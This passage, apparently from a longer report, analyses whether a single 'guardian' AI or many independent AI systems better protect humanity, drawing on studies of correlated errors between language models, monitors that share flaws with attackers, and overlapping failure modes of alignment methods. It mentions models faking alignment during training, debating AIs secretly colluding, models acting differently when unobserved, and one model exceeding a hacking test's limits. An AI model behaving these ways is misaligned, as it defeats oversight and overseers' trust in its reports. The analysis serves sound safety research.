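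Nobody knows how many separate chances today's AI systems represent, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

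Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

Differences between companies are therefore a poor guide to independence, but researchers can measure it more directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together, since answers with shared patterns compress better as a pair. They repeated the measurement after scrambling the characters in each answer, so that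 they could remove the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared.

Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made little difference (0.141 versus 0.139). Choosing models with dissimilar patterns might therefore halve the overlap in their mistakes but would not remove it.

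These studies measured wrong answers to questions, not attacks on people. Two models might make the same factual mistakes but respond differently to a chance to seize power, or they might answer questions differently but share a dangerous goal.

Diversity among ordinary systems makes it more likely that at least one of them will help people, as with the 22 systems, but it also creates more separate chances of an attack. If *q* is the same in both cases, a hundred independent systems are safer from attack than a hundred copies only if the harmless ones stop more than about 99 per cent of harmful attempts. Developers might also find it easier to test one model thoroughly than a hundred different ones. But if the copies fail, no healthy system remains to help people recover.

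### When the guardian has the same flaw

The survival model also assumes that the guardian fails independently of the systems it watches. If developers build the guardian from the same model as those systems and every copy fails together, the guardian will be untrustworthy exactly when people need it. The probability of survival is then *q* with or without a guardian.

The guardian could also be loyal to people and still have the same blind spots as their attackers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, studies this problem in software, where AI models now write programs, check them for flaws and try to break into them. The chance that a flaw gets past a check is

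(chance that a flaw arises) × (chance that the check misses a flaw) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the flaws one model tends to introduce are also the ones the checking model tends to miss. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio, the share of flaws that get through divided by the share that would get through if the two models failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the models fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

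The same thing could happen to a guardian. Suppose it is tested on equal numbers of two kinds of attack, and it misses 2 per cent of the first kind and 18 per cent of the second. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent, so it seems to have *b* = 0.9. If the real attackers come from a similar model and mostly use the second kind, the miss rate will be close to 18 per cent.

The effect can be much larger. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a triage system with three AI agents, whose joint error rate was 3.53 times what it would be if their errors were independent. The agents agreed in 57 per cent of the errors, so their agreement was not a reliable sign that they were right. If a guardian missed attacks 3.53 times as often as its tests suggested, it would stop about 65 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent.

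Using different models helps, but the benefit is limited. Ghanem describes an experiment in which majority votes among three programs written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five programs achieved less than half the improvement possible if their failures had been independent. Companies train on much of the same public data, so their models can share blind spots.

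Ghanem therefore also recommends checks that do not depend on a language model, such as proof checkers and programs that search for known types of flaw. These miss different problems than an AI system does, but they can only check properties that somebody has specified. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a program meets a specification that permits something harmful.

### Changing the other assumptions

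Several other assumptions affect the threshold for *g*. The table uses a hundred independent systems and a guardian that stops 90 per cent of attempts, and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Threshold for *g* at *q* = 0.99 | Threshold for *g* at *q* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Guardian misses 3.53 times as many attacks | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Concentrated power costs 20% of the future's value | 0.51 | No value is high enough |
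| Each harmful system destroys only a tenth of what is left | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| An untrustworthy guardian leaves people a fifth of the value | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Wars between ordinary systems have a 20% chance of killing everyone | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| The danger returns for ten periods, but *g* is a single gamble | 0.0001 | 0.41 |

Concentrated power can reduce the value of the future even if the guardian works as intended, for example because a few people's values shape everything. At *q* = 0.999, losing more than about 9 per cent of that value makes the guardian a bad choice even if it is certain to be trustworthy. A world without a guardian may lose value too. Millidge (2026) suggests that having many AI systems would let people learn from mistakes and improve alignment over time, but that evolutionary competition between the systems could gradually erode human values. If both worlds lost the same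 share of their value, the original threshold would apply.

The case for a guardian is weaker if each failure of an ordinary AI system does only partial harm, because a guardian's failure would still be total. The threshold for choosing a guardian falls again if an untrustworthy one would leave people something, as a ruler who only taxed them might.

The last row concerns the one-time gamble that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention. If ordinary systems bring a new danger every decade, but a guardian that starts out trustworthy stays that way, the guardian's advantage grows with each decade. At *q* = 0.999, the chance of survival without a guardian falls from 90 per cent over one decade to 37 per cent over ten. If the guardian could also go wrong in any decade, perhaps because new people took it over, the threshold of 0.91 would apply to each decade separately.

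### Where the next unit of effort should go

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg offer a rule for dividing effort between layers of protection. In their model, a disaster causes extinction only if it gets past three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances of getting past each layer, so halving any one of them halves the total. People should therefore ask which of these chances their money can halve the most times.

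The first improvements to a layer usually take the least effort, so a large budget should cover all three layers, while a small one may do the most good in a single layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a chance close to 100 per cent can be much harder to halve than a smaller one. In their example, people could do little to stop a large asteroid strike from becoming a global catastrophe, so they should put their money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

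In the survival model, raising *q* is prevention and raising *b* is response. Shelters and independent food supplies are resilience, and would limit how much a harmful system could destroy. But a guardian differs from an ordinary layer because it can cause the disaster itself. When the dangers are small, the total chance of disaster with a guardian is roughly

(1 − *g*) + *N*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Halving 1 − *q* or 1 − *b* therefore has the same effect, because both halve the number of attacks that get through, but neither reduces the danger from the guardian. The table gives the improvement in the chance of survival from halving each kind of failure, starting from *q* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.9:

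| What effort halves | Guardian with *g* = 0.8 | Guardian with *g* = 0.98 | No guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guardian is untrustworthy | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Chance that an ordinary system is harmful | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| Share of attacks the guardian misses | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0 |

If nobody is likely to build a guardian, effort should go to raising *q*, because research on *b* and *g* has no effect in this model unless a guardian exists. No developer is publicly known to have the lead a guardian would need. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody builds a guardian with *g* = 0.8. On average, halving the harm from ordinary systems raises the chance of survival by about 0.18, while halving the guardian's chance of being untrustworthy raises it by about 0.03. Effort on ordinary systems is better unless halving their harm takes more than about six times as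 much work.

It could easily take that much, because it has to reach every system. If only half of the hundred systems improve, the gain without a guardian falls from 0.24 to 0.10. A laboratory that can make only its own models safer therefore has good reason to share its methods with other developers, including those who release models anyone can download. A government might be able to do more by requiring all developers to meet a minimum standard.

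If a guardian is likely, effort should go to *g* as long as the guardian is more dangerous than the attacks it would miss. With *g* = 0.8, the guardian has a 20 per cent chance of ruining everything, while the ordinary systems have about a 10 per cent chance of getting an attack past it. Someone working on *g* should also ask which part of it is weakest. If the guardian is well aligned but a few officials could misuse it, better alignment will help less than giving more people control of the guardian.

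Once a guardian is very likely to be trustworthy, making it stronger or making the ordinary systems safer becomes more useful. Strengthening the guardian before then can backfire. The model treats *g* as fixed, but in practice more surveillance and better weapons would make an untrustworthy guardian more dangerous and give people a stronger reason to steal it.

Shared defences, such as faster vaccine production and better software repairs, avoid this problem because they don't need a guardian. If they stopped half of all harmful attempts, the chance of survival at *q* = 0.99 would rise from 0.37 to 0.61. The threshold for a guardian that stopped 90 per cent of the remaining attempts would then rise from 0.40 to 0.64. A planner who is unsure whether to build a guardian can therefore spend money on shared defences without regretting it later.

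A second guardian is useful only if both are very trustworthy. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which an extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the plane. If two guardians independently stop 90 per cent of attempts each, together they miss only 1 per cent, but people are safe only if both are trustworthy. With *q* raised from 0.9 to 0.99, the second guardian improves survival only if *g* is above about 0.91 for each.

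Human guards cause the same problem. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. They warn managers against assuming that more guards mean more security, and against relying on any single safeguard. Organisations miss such threats partly because they trust people they have carefully selected. The developers of a guardian AI would have the same reason to trust it.

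### Research that helps with all three

Some research could both make ordinary systems safer and produce a more trustworthy and effective guardian. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why researchers should look for methods that fail in different circumstances. If ten safety methods each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10 per cent, and a single method with a 1 per cent chance of failing would be safer than all ten combined.

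Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that several methods requiring few resources fail in almost the same circumstances. Training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. All three may also fail if a system learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

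Other methods have different weaknesses. In one, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. This might expose a deceptive system, but it could fail if the debaters secretly cooperated. Another method changes a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. Collusion wouldn't affect it, but it might fail if the model learned early to deceive. Dung and Mai think combining the two could prevent most of the failures on their list, if researchers can make them work together. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and nobody has measured how often these methods fail together.

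All but one of the seven methods could fail because a model behaves well in training but not in new situations. Learning why this happens would help with both ordinary systems and a guardian. It could also help a guardian predict when other systems will turn harmful, raising *b*. Better ways of testing models that suspect they are being tested would help with both kinds of system too, because nobody can estimate *q* or *g* reliably without them.

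The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. It might avoid many of the usual problems, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary AI, so companies would have little reason to use it. They suggest that governments fund such projects. A system without goals could not act as a guardian by itself, but it might check a guardian's plans without sharing its motives.

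### What should change the division

A planner should revisit the division as new evidence arrives, particularly after any of the following:

| Observation | What it suggests | Where effort should move |
|---|---|---|
| Models behave worse when they are sure nobody is testing them | *q* and *g* are lower than measured | Better tests and research on new situations |
| Developers of rival systems stay within a few weeks of one another | A guardian is unlikely to gain the lead it needs | Ordinary systems and shared defences |
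| Models from different companies make more of the same mistakes | There are fewer separate chances, and a guardian is more likely to have the same flaw | Checks that don't depend on similar models |
| Ordinary systems regularly stop harmful ones | Many systems can protect people without one ruler | Ordinary systems, with less effort on a guardian |
| A guardian's score falls on attacks it has never seen | *b* is lower than it seemed | New defences before the guardian gets more authority |
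| Outsiders can inspect a guardian's training and block improper orders | *g* is higher, and concentrated power costs less | The guardian's effectiveness |

The same observation can matter differently for different parts of welfare. If more systems turn out to be mildly aligned, people may have less need for a guardian to protect them from attack but still need a strongly aligned system to develop expensive cures.

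### Common mistakes

Wrongly assuming that AI systems fail independently changes the results more than any other mistake. In the survival model, this assumption makes a world without a guardian look much more dangerous than it would be if the systems were copies of one model. In the thought experiment with 22 systems, it makes the same world look safer. If all 22 are copies of a model with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is also 10 per cent, but assuming independence gives 90 per cent.

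Averaging *q* can have a similar effect. Suppose a planner thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.981. The average is 0.99, which gives a 37 per cent chance of survival without a guardian. But survival is about 90 per cent likely in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, so the average chance is about 53 per cent. This raises the threshold for *g* from 0.40 to 0.58. A planner should calculate the chance of survival for each possible value of *q* and then average the results.

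Another error is to treat human welfare as a single good. The survival model covers only attacks that one system can carry out alone. A high *q* does not mean that any system would spend much on curing a disease. A planner who wants both safety and cures should estimate each separately and divide the budget between them.

Test results can also give the wrong values for *q* and *b*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, but 34/43 would be the wrong value for its *q*, because most of its work gives it no comparable reason to attack anyone. A low rate of harm in everyday use would make it look safer than it is, because everyday use rarely gives it such a reason. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a guard force that is highly effective against three attackers may be hopeless against ten. A value of 90 per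 cent for *b* therefore means little unless the planner also states how strong the attacks are.

Planners can also trust a simple model too much. Bunn examined Sagan's model of guards who try less hard when they have more colleagues. In that model, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed one detail, so that each extra guard cut the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and it never collapsed. With a cut of 5 per cent, it soon became almost 100 per cent effective and stayed there.

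Bunn concluded that theory alone could not settle how many guards a nuclear plant needs, and recommended collecting data from mock attacks. The plants already held such exercises, with both sides using harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag. The guards knew when an exercise was taking place, which made the results less realistic, but the exercises still revealed weaknesses that the plants could fix. Researchers could test a possible guardian AI similarly, by varying the number and strength of the attackers and whether they came from the same model as the guardian. They would also have to vary how easily the guardian could recognise the test.
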